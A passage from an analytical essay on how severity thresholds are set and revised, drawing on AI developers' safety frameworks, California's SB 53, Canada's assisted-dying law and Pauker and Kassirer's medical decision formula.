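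|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Rewrote its policy around separate capability thresholds and required safeguards | A year's experience had shown a need for more flexibility |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk | It didn't meet the new criteria for tracking |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without them | Other developers' releases could change the overall level of risk |
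| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for harmful manipulation | Models might change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Stopped promising to pause if it couldn't meet its strictest standards alone | Pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace |

Within five months, OpenAI and Google DeepMind moved in opposite directions on much the same danger. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules, while Google DeepMind thought the worst cases deserved a threshold. Both explanations are reasonable, but the companies can't both have been reacting to a plain fact about how dangerous manipulation had become. Their different definitions of severe harm probably influenced their decisions more than any new evidence did.

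A change in a policy's structure can make it hard to tell whether the policy became looser. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed a model's release only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version allows the release of a "High" model with sufficient safeguards. This may not be looser, because the earlier rating described the risk left after safeguards and the later one describes what the model can do. A model rated "High" in 2025 might have been rated "medium" under the 2023 framework. An outsider could tell only if OpenAI scored the same model under both frameworks.

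Some revisions are convenient for the organization that has to meet the standard. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under its stricter "ASL-3" standard, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the standard had to withstand. It may have been right that defending against them was impractical at that stage. But it had set the requirement long before it had to meet it, and it removed this part just before it would have applied.

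### Telling learning from convenience

A company may revise a severity threshold because it has learned something or because the threshold has become inconvenient, and it may publish the same revision and explanation in either case. Outsiders can't see the motive, but they can check several facts that bear on it.

The timing of a revision is the most informative evidence of why it was made. A threshold revised a year before any model approaches it can hardly be a response to a particular test result. If the company revises it after seeing the result, it should face a much higher burden of proof. The same applies when a company tightens a threshold, because the change could be aimed at a competitor, although that is a smaller worry.

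It also helps if the company said beforehand what would change its mind. Newsom's veto message did this loosely, so readers can now compare his later decisions with it. A company could be more precise, for example by stating that it will raise a biological threshold if a trial with at least 200 novices shows no measurable benefit from the model. If the trial shows this and the company raises the threshold as promised, it seems to have learned from the evidence. A change made for a reason nobody had mentioned before may also reflect learning, but readers have less reason to believe that it does.

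Another check is whether the company applies its reason consistently. If a capability has become too hard to measure, that is a reason not to rely on the threshold, but it doesn't show that the danger has gone. A company that has really found its tests unreliable should become more cautious about models close to the threshold, unless it has other evidence that they are safe.

A series of revisions can show whether a company is honestly learning or following convenience, though a single revision rarely can. Suppose a company that is honestly learning loosens a threshold in half of its revisions, and a company guided by convenience does so in 90 percent. One loosening is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely from the company guided by convenience, which is weak evidence. Five in a row are (0.9/0.5)⁵ ≈ 19 times as likely. This calculation assumes that the original thresholds were as likely to be too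 strict as too lax. If a company deliberately started too strict, as Raman and colleagues recommend while evidence is poor, it would mostly loosen its thresholds even if it were learning honestly. Developers who set a cautious threshold should therefore say so at the time, because the explanation is much less convincing if it first appears in the revision.

### Safeguards on revision

A fixed review date separates the decision to revise a threshold from the pressure of a particular release. SB 53's yearly review can only recommend changes, and it doesn't have to consider the figure of 50. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law "lacks updateability" even though legislators acknowledged in it that it may go out of date. AB 1 shows that legislators can reopen a definition quickly when they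 want to, but they did so after a summer of alarming incidents. A scheduled review would have made them consider the number in a quiet year as well.

Publishing the reasons for changing a threshold lets other people check them. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The deadline runs from the change, so a company could loosen a threshold, release a model and explain itself afterwards. Requiring the explanation 30 days before a looser threshold takes effect would add little burden and would give critics time to respond. The explanation also needs to refer back to the original standard. The shuttle engineers had written reasons for every flight, but at each review they asked whether the latest damage was much worse than the last and did not compare it with the original standard. A good justification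 would therefore compare the new threshold with the first version as well as with the one it replaces.

The decision can also be given to someone the threshold does not bind. A developer that sets a threshold it must meet has a conflict of interest. Legislators and regulators have a smaller stake in any particular release, but they face their own pressures, as the lobbying over SB 53 showed, and they may know less about the models. Developers could propose a change, independent evaluators could check the evidence for it, and a public body could decide. AB 1's embedded evaluators could do the checking, since they would see the test results themselves.

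Reviewers' standards can also drift without anyone deciding to change them. This needs a separate remedy because there is no revision to review. An organisation can keep a set of old cases with agreed ratings and mix some of them, unlabelled, into reviewers' ordinary work. If reviewers now rate a 2025 case as less serious than their predecessors did, either the standard has moved or the old rating was wrong, and the organisation can investigate which. These cases may also keep reviewers alert. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more likely to spot rare ones afterwards.

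Finally, the procedure can make thresholds harder to loosen than to tighten. A safety officer might be able to lower a threshold immediately and without anyone else's approval, while raising it would require outside approval and a waiting period, and the change couldn't apply to a model already under assessment. This makes sense when wrongly loosening a threshold could lead to a disaster and wrongly tightening it could lead to a delay.

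But such a rule pushes thresholds down even when the evidence is balanced. Suppose that over eight reviews there are four good arguments for cutting a threshold of 50 casualties by a fifth and four for raising it by a quarter. If all of them succeeded, the changes would cancel out. If every cut succeeds but only half of the increases do, the threshold ends at 50 × 0.8⁴ × 1.25² = 32. After enough reviews, the agency would be handling reports of trivial events. Having each emergency tightening expire, perhaps after a year, would limit this. The lower threshold would apply immediately, but its supporters would have to make the full case for keeping it past the expiry date.

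## The arguments for and against fixing the threshold in advance

A threshold may not seem worth writing down if experts never agreed on it and people keep having to revise it. The alternative is to let a doctor, regulator or company judge each case as it arises.

### The case for fixing it early

The argument for fixing a threshold in advance has four premises:

- It is harder to bend under commercial pressure.
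- It tells people what is expected of them.
- It allows fast action.
- It treats like cases alike.

If these are true, even a mediocre threshold could do more good than a wise decision that comes too late.

The premise about commercial pressure is plausible because a company's incentives change as a release approaches. A strict threshold costs it little before it has trained the model. Once it has spent a billion dollars, each week of delay is expensive, and executives may easily see evidence of danger as inconclusive. A written threshold requires them to comply with it or change it, and a change leaves a record. But companies can also lobby while legislators are choosing the number, pick an easier test, or interpret a word in their own favor, such as the "many" critical systems in OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold. The premise therefore holds mainly for thresholds that a company can't change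 alone and that depend on facts it can't reinterpret.

How fast officials can respond depends more on how quickly they can tell that a threshold has been met than on whether it was fixed in advance. A laboratory can confirm a case of smallpox, so an official can act at once. If the threshold is 50 casualties, counting them may take weeks. A fixed threshold can even delay action if people who see trouble coming wait until it is met.

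A threshold fixed in advance treats like cases alike only when they are alike in what it measures. Under SB 53, an incident that seriously injures 51 people can pass the casualty threshold, while one that kills 49 does not. Few people would call the first worse. Officials also apply fixed rules unevenly, as when 64 percent of national health offices broke the rule that two yes answers require notification. But researchers could discover this only because they had a written rule to compare the decisions with.

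The remaining premise is that a threshold tells people what is expected of them. Canadian doctors who had to apply a new law on assisted dying mostly did not ask for a precise threshold, so even this premise, which looks like the safest of the four, may be open to question.

### What Canadian clinicians wanted

In February 2015, in *Carter v. Canada*, Canada's Supreme Court struck down the ban on doctor-assisted death for competent adults who clearly consent and have a "grievous and irremediable medical condition" that causes them enduring and intolerable suffering. The court added that "irremediable" doesn't require patients to accept treatments they find unacceptable. It didn't define "grievous", so Parliament had to decide whether to define it.

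A parliamentary committee, the Special Joint Committee on Physician-Assisted Dying, took evidence on the question on January 26, 2016. Benoît Pelletier, a law professor who had served on a federal consultation panel, said most people the panel asked had wanted a definition. But he added that "no one really came up with a definition" fit for a law (*Evidence*, 2016).

The committee then heard from Jennifer Gibson and Maureen Taylor, who chaired an advisory group for the provinces and territories. They reported that a few clinicians wanted the law to define the phrase, but most said this wouldn't work. Clinicians wanted to know that they were following the rules and wouldn't be liable, and they asked legislators not to define the conditions too narrowly. Taylor suggested defining "grievous" as "very severe or serious", which she said obviously excludes acne (openparliament.ca's *Evidence of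 meeting #5 for Physician-Assisted Dying in the 42nd Parliament* names the speakers). Her definition gives little help with less obvious cases.

The clinicians' two requests are compatible. A narrow definition protects a doctor whose patient fits it, but it forces the doctor to turn away someone who suffers just as much from a condition the drafters hadn't considered. A procedure can protect the doctor without excluding that patient, as long as the law accepts an honest decision by a doctor who followed the required steps.

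The *PDAM Committee Report*, by the Special Joint Committee on Physician-Assisted Dying, describes a strong consensus against listing qualifying conditions and concludes that people already understood the terms well enough. Its recommendations included approval by two independent doctors, yearly national reports and a review of the law every four years.

Parliament wrote a definition anyway. Under its 2016 law, patients qualified only if they had a "serious and incurable" condition, an advanced and irreversible decline, and intolerable suffering that no acceptable treatment could relieve, and if their natural death was "reasonably foreseeable". Gupta and Downie (2025), in *Interpreting and operationalizing the incurability requirement in Canada’s assisted dying legislation*, point out that the law defined none of the key clinical terms. The longer definition therefore gave clinicians more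 words to interpret without the legal certainty they had asked for. They had to work out for themselves what "incurable" meant, and could go to prison if they got it wrong.

In 2018 a group of experts proposed that a condition is incurable if no treatment acceptable to the patient can cure it. Gupta and Downie give the example of a person with bowel cancer who has a 50 percent chance of remission at five years with treatment. If this person makes an informed decision to refuse it, the cancer could count as incurable, though the person would still have to meet the other requirements. A patient with an identical tumour who accepts treatment would not have an incurable disease. Whether the law then treats like cases alike depends on whether a patient's wishes are considered part of the case.

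The testimony is second-hand, since Gibson and Taylor were summarising what others had told them. It also concerns an unusual decision, in which a mistake either ends a life or prolongs intolerable suffering. A doctor who knows the patient has good reason to want discretion. A company deciding whether to report an incident has less need of it, and AI companies have complained that the EU's terms are too vague. The premise that thresholds tell people what is expected therefore looks stronger for reporting than for decisions about individual patients.

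### The case against fixing it

Opponents of fixing thresholds in advance can argue that no line is right when people disagree about what is serious. Even "terminal illness", which sounds like a medical fact, is hard to define. Oregon's assisted dying law requires a disease that will cause death within six months. One witness told a Canadian committee that only people with less than four weeks to live should qualify, and another called the category vague and arbitrary. British witnesses had the same difficulty with an assisted dying bill, according to Care England's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025).

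One reply is that judging case by case also sets a threshold, but a less visible one. Suppose a regulator with no written threshold investigates AI incidents with 30, 45 and 60 casualties and ignores those with 5, 12 and 20. Its threshold is evidently between 20 and 30, but companies have to infer that from its decisions. If it later ignores an incident with 40 casualties, outsiders can't tell whether it considered something else, such as how badly people were hurt, or was simply inconsistent.

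This reply shows that nobody can avoid drawing a line, but not that all lines are equally good. A person who looks at the whole case can consider facts that a simple number leaves out. The question is then who should judge. In Canada, medical regulators in Ontario, Alberta and Manitoba wrote their own definitions of "grievous and irremediable" after the court's ruling, so until Parliament passed a law, professional bodies rather than legislators decided what the phrase meant in those provinces.

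Another objection is that companies may adjust their figures to stay just below a threshold. A bank that wants to avoid reporting an incident under the EU's financial rules could leave some staff time out of its costs and arrive at €98,000 instead of €104,000. A regulator can sometimes detect this if it has access to records of incidents that the bank didn't report. If those records and the bank's reports together show 40 incidents that cost between €90,000 and €100,000 but only five between €100,000 and €110,000, someone is probably adjusting the estimates. Some thresholds are also harder to game than others, since it's much harder to hide a death than to lower an estimate of damage. Leaving the decision to an official's discretion also allows gaming, because a company can try to persuade the official.

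Fixed thresholds also miss harms that nobody foresaw. The Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53's reporting rules less than a year after legislators wrote them. The usual remedy is an open clause, like the "important medical event" in drug safety, which allows judgment only in cases the fixed criteria don't cover. Deciding everything case by case wouldn't necessarily catch more unforeseen harms, because a regulator can't judge incidents it doesn't know about.

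The hardest objection to answer is that a threshold gives one group's values the force of law. Kleiderman and colleagues describe a concern that governments could use the label "serious" to press people into having a prenatal test or not having certain children. They also note that patient organisations for the same condition may lobby for opposite policies. Whichever policy the government chooses, some people with the condition will be subject to a judgment they reject.

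But case-by-case decisions also impose someone's values, often those of whichever doctor or official is on duty. A written threshold at least gives people something to challenge. Jean Truchon and Nicole Gladu, who both had disabilities, challenged the assisted-dying requirement that a patient's natural death be reasonably foreseeable, and in 2019 a Quebec judge struck it down. If individual doctors had turned them away on their own judgment, the court would have had no such rule to strike down. This argument is weaker for thresholds that a company writes for itself, because the people at risk can't vote on them and usually can't challenge them in court.

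### Pauker and Kassirer's formula

Some thresholds are easier to agree on than others, and a formula from medicine helps to explain why. In the 1970s, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how likely a disease has to be before a doctor should treat it when no further test is available. The same reasoning applies to other responses to possible harm. Let *p* be the probability that a harm is serious, *C* the cost of acting needlessly, and *B* the net benefit of acting when it is needed. Acting is worthwhile when its expected benefit, *pB*, exceeds its expected cost, (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

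*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

This is the earlier rule for weighing false alarms against misses, except that *B* accounts for the harm that remains after acting. For example, *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* assigns a harm of 95 to a missed disease, 15 to one that doctors find and treat, and 5 to an unnecessary intervention. *B* is then 95 − 15 = 80, and doctors should intervene when the probability of disease is above 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6 percent.

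Suppose three experts agree on how likely an AI model is to cause serious harm, but not on how bad that harm would be. They put *B* at 10, 50 and 200. All three put the loss from a needless report at 1 and the loss from a needless delay to a release at 100. The table shows how likely serious harm must be before each expert would act.

| Net benefit of acting when needed (*B*) | Threshold for a report (*C* = 1) | Threshold for delaying a release (*C* = 100) |
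|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 91% |
| 50 | 2% | 67% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 33% |

All three would report an event with more than a 9 percent chance of serious harm, and none would report one with less than a 0.5 percent chance. They disagree only about events between those figures, a range of less than 9 percentage points. For a release, they disagree about everything between 33 and 91 percent, a range of 58 points.

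Experts won't necessarily disagree less often about reports, because that depends on the cases that come up. If most incidents have between a 1 and 5 percent chance of being serious, the three experts will disagree about nearly all of them. If hardly any model has even a 33 percent chance of causing serious harm, they will almost always agree to release.

The more important difference is how much each expert thinks is lost when they are overruled. Suppose legislators adopt the middle expert's threshold for both decisions. For a report, the expert with the highest *B* will think that ignoring an event just below 2 percent loses about 3 units on average (0.02 × 200 − 0.98 × 1). The expert with the lowest *B* will think that reporting an event just above 2 percent wastes about 0.8 units. For a release, the corresponding losses are about 100 and 27 units. People can accept a reporting threshold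 they consider wrong because the losses are small, but they have much more reason to keep fighting over a release threshold.

A threshold is also easier to agree on if its trigger is a strong sign of danger. Suppose all three experts think a theft of model weights has at least a 10 percent chance of leading to serious harm. Each of them would then report every theft, and legislators could require such reports without deciding who is right about *B*.

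### Where the example's assumptions fail

On these figures, even the most worried expert would release a model with a 30 percent chance of causing serious harm. This result depends on the assumption that preventing the harm is worth at most twice as much as avoiding a delay, and it would be absurd if the harm were a catastrophe. If the experts instead put *B* at 10,000, 50,000 and 200,000, their thresholds for delaying a release would be about 1, 0.2 and 0.05 percent. They would all delay a model with a 5 percent chance of catastrophe. For many models, though, the decision would depend on whether the chance was nearer 0.05 or 1 percent, and nobody can yet estimate it that precisely.

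The formula also assumes that *p* and *B* are independent. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, show how this can fail in medicine. A patient who has had a blood clot may get another, and doctors diagnose the recurrence by finding the clot that treatment was meant to prevent. Doctors who use the formula therefore count the clot twice, in the probability of disease and in the benefit of treatment. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues instead treat the patient's underlying tendency to form clots as certain and calculate how high the risk of a new clot must be to justify treatment. That threshold is the risk of harm from the drug divided by the share of clots it prevents. If a drug causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevents 80 percent of clots, doctors should give it when the risk of a clot is above 2.5 percent, or above 5 percent if the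 patient considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot.

The word "serious" can create a similar problem in AI. An expert who counts only disasters as serious will probably give a high *B* and a low *p*, while one who counts any injury will give a lower *B* and a higher *p*. Suppose the first puts *B* at 200 and *p* at 0.1 percent, and the second puts *B* at 10 and *p* at 5 percent. Their reporting thresholds are 0.5 and 9 percent, so neither would report the event, because each expert's *p* is below their own threshold. People whose thresholds look far apart may therefore make the same decision.

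Acting may also fail to prevent the harm. In *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk*, Felder and Mayrhofer (2017) extend the formula to treatments that sometimes fail. If a competitor is likely to release an equally dangerous model, a delay might prevent the harm only half the time. For the most worried expert in the example, *B* would fall from 200 to 100, raising the threshold for delaying the release from 33 to 50 percent.

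Finally, the formula doesn't specify whose costs and benefits count. A company bears much of the cost of a delay, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. If it gives their benefit only a tenth of its true weight, a *B* of 200 becomes 20, and its threshold for delaying the release rises from 33 to 83 percent. The company could be honest about the evidence and still release far too readily. This is a better argument for having someone else set the threshold than for setting it early, since a company can give strangers too little weight whether it sets the threshold early or late.

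### Four compromises

A short list of events that always count as serious avoids disagreement by covering only cases people agree on. Under the formula, an event belongs on the list if its chance of being serious is above even the most reluctant expert's threshold. In the example, that threshold is 9 percent for a report, which a theft of model weights might well meet, and 91 percent for a delayed release, which almost nothing would meet before the harm had happened. A list is therefore much more useful for triggering minor responses than drastic ones. It is also a poor basis for decisions about individual patients, because a diagnosis doesn't show how much a person is suffering. The main risk is that people will treat the list as complete and ignore everything else.

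Graded responses deal with disputed cases. If reporting is easy and a delay would be very disruptive, experts who can't agree on a delay may still agree on a report. Another intermediate step is to gather more information. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, replaced the single threshold with two. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders a test between the two, and treats immediately above the higher one.

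Such a test can narrow the experts' disagreement without ending it. Suppose a further safety test costs 5 units, detects 90 percent of models that would cause serious harm, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. UCSF's course slides derive the lower threshold for testing, and the same method gives the upper one. The expert who puts *B* at 50 would order the test when the chance of harm is between 27 and 89 percent, and the expert who puts it at 200 would do so between 8 and 77 percent. These two disagreed about every model between 33 and 67 percent when no test was available, but now they would test all of those models and follow the result. The expert who puts *B* at 10 would still release any model below 79 percent without testing it.

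One drawback of graded responses is that each step needs its own threshold, so there are more thresholds to argue about, although each matters less. A mild response can also become an excuse for postponing a stronger one. For example, a company might keep commissioning tests on a model it should hold back.

A fixed procedure specifies who decides and how, instead of defining what is serious. It suits decisions that depend on individual circumstances, and it can give the people who follow it the legal protection that Canadian clinicians wanted. But a procedure also contains thresholds, such as the number of doctors who must approve. If two doctors decide independently and each has a 50 percent chance of approving a borderline patient, the patient has a 25 percent chance of qualifying when both must approve and a 75 percent chance when one is enough. Whoever chooses between these rules has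 to decide whether it is worse to approve a patient wrongly or to refuse one wrongly, just as someone setting a numerical threshold would.

People can also reject the procedure. In 2026 a new parliamentary committee considered whether Canadians whose only condition is a mental illness should have access to medical assistance in dying. *Dissenting Report*, by three of its senators (Moodie, Wallin and Wells, 2026), called the committee's process "highly irregular and flawed" and criticised the quality of its evidence. The senators wanted the government to ask the Supreme Court to clarify the law instead of accepting the majority's recommendations. A procedure settles a disagreement only if the losing side trusts it, and they are least likely to trust it when the values at stake matter most to people.

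A provisional number with a review date is most useful when new evidence is likely to arrive before that date. It lets people act now without claiming to have found the right answer. Its effect depends largely on what happens if nobody acts by the deadline. SB 53's figure of 50 stays in force by default, so anyone who wants to change it has to persuade the Legislature. In contrast, Canada's Parliament voted in 2021 to exclude people whose only condition is a mental illness from assisted dying, but only until 2023, so keeping the exclusion after that required a new law.

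That should have pushed legislators to settle the question. Instead, they extended the exclusion to 2024 and then to 2027. In October 2026 the government introduced a bill to make it indefinite (Aiello, *Liberals table bill restricting access to MAID for mental illness*, 2026), and in November MPs voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to committee (The Canadian Press, *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases*, 2026). The bill may have been a reasonable response to the evidence, since most of the experts who testified in 2026 opposed expanding access. But the question of when a mental illness is incurable was never likely to have an answer by a particular date. The expert panel that studied it in 2022 concluded that no fixed rule could set how many treatments a patient must have tried, or for how long.

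A review date works better for a question that a planned study could answer, such as how much a model helps novices to make a weapon. Legislators could schedule the review for when the results are due. If they also have to choose a default, the formula offers some guidance. The more harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm, the stronger the case for keeping the stricter threshold until someone justifies a looser one. In assisted dying, however, people disagree about which error is the miss, so legislators would be taking a side even by choosing a default.
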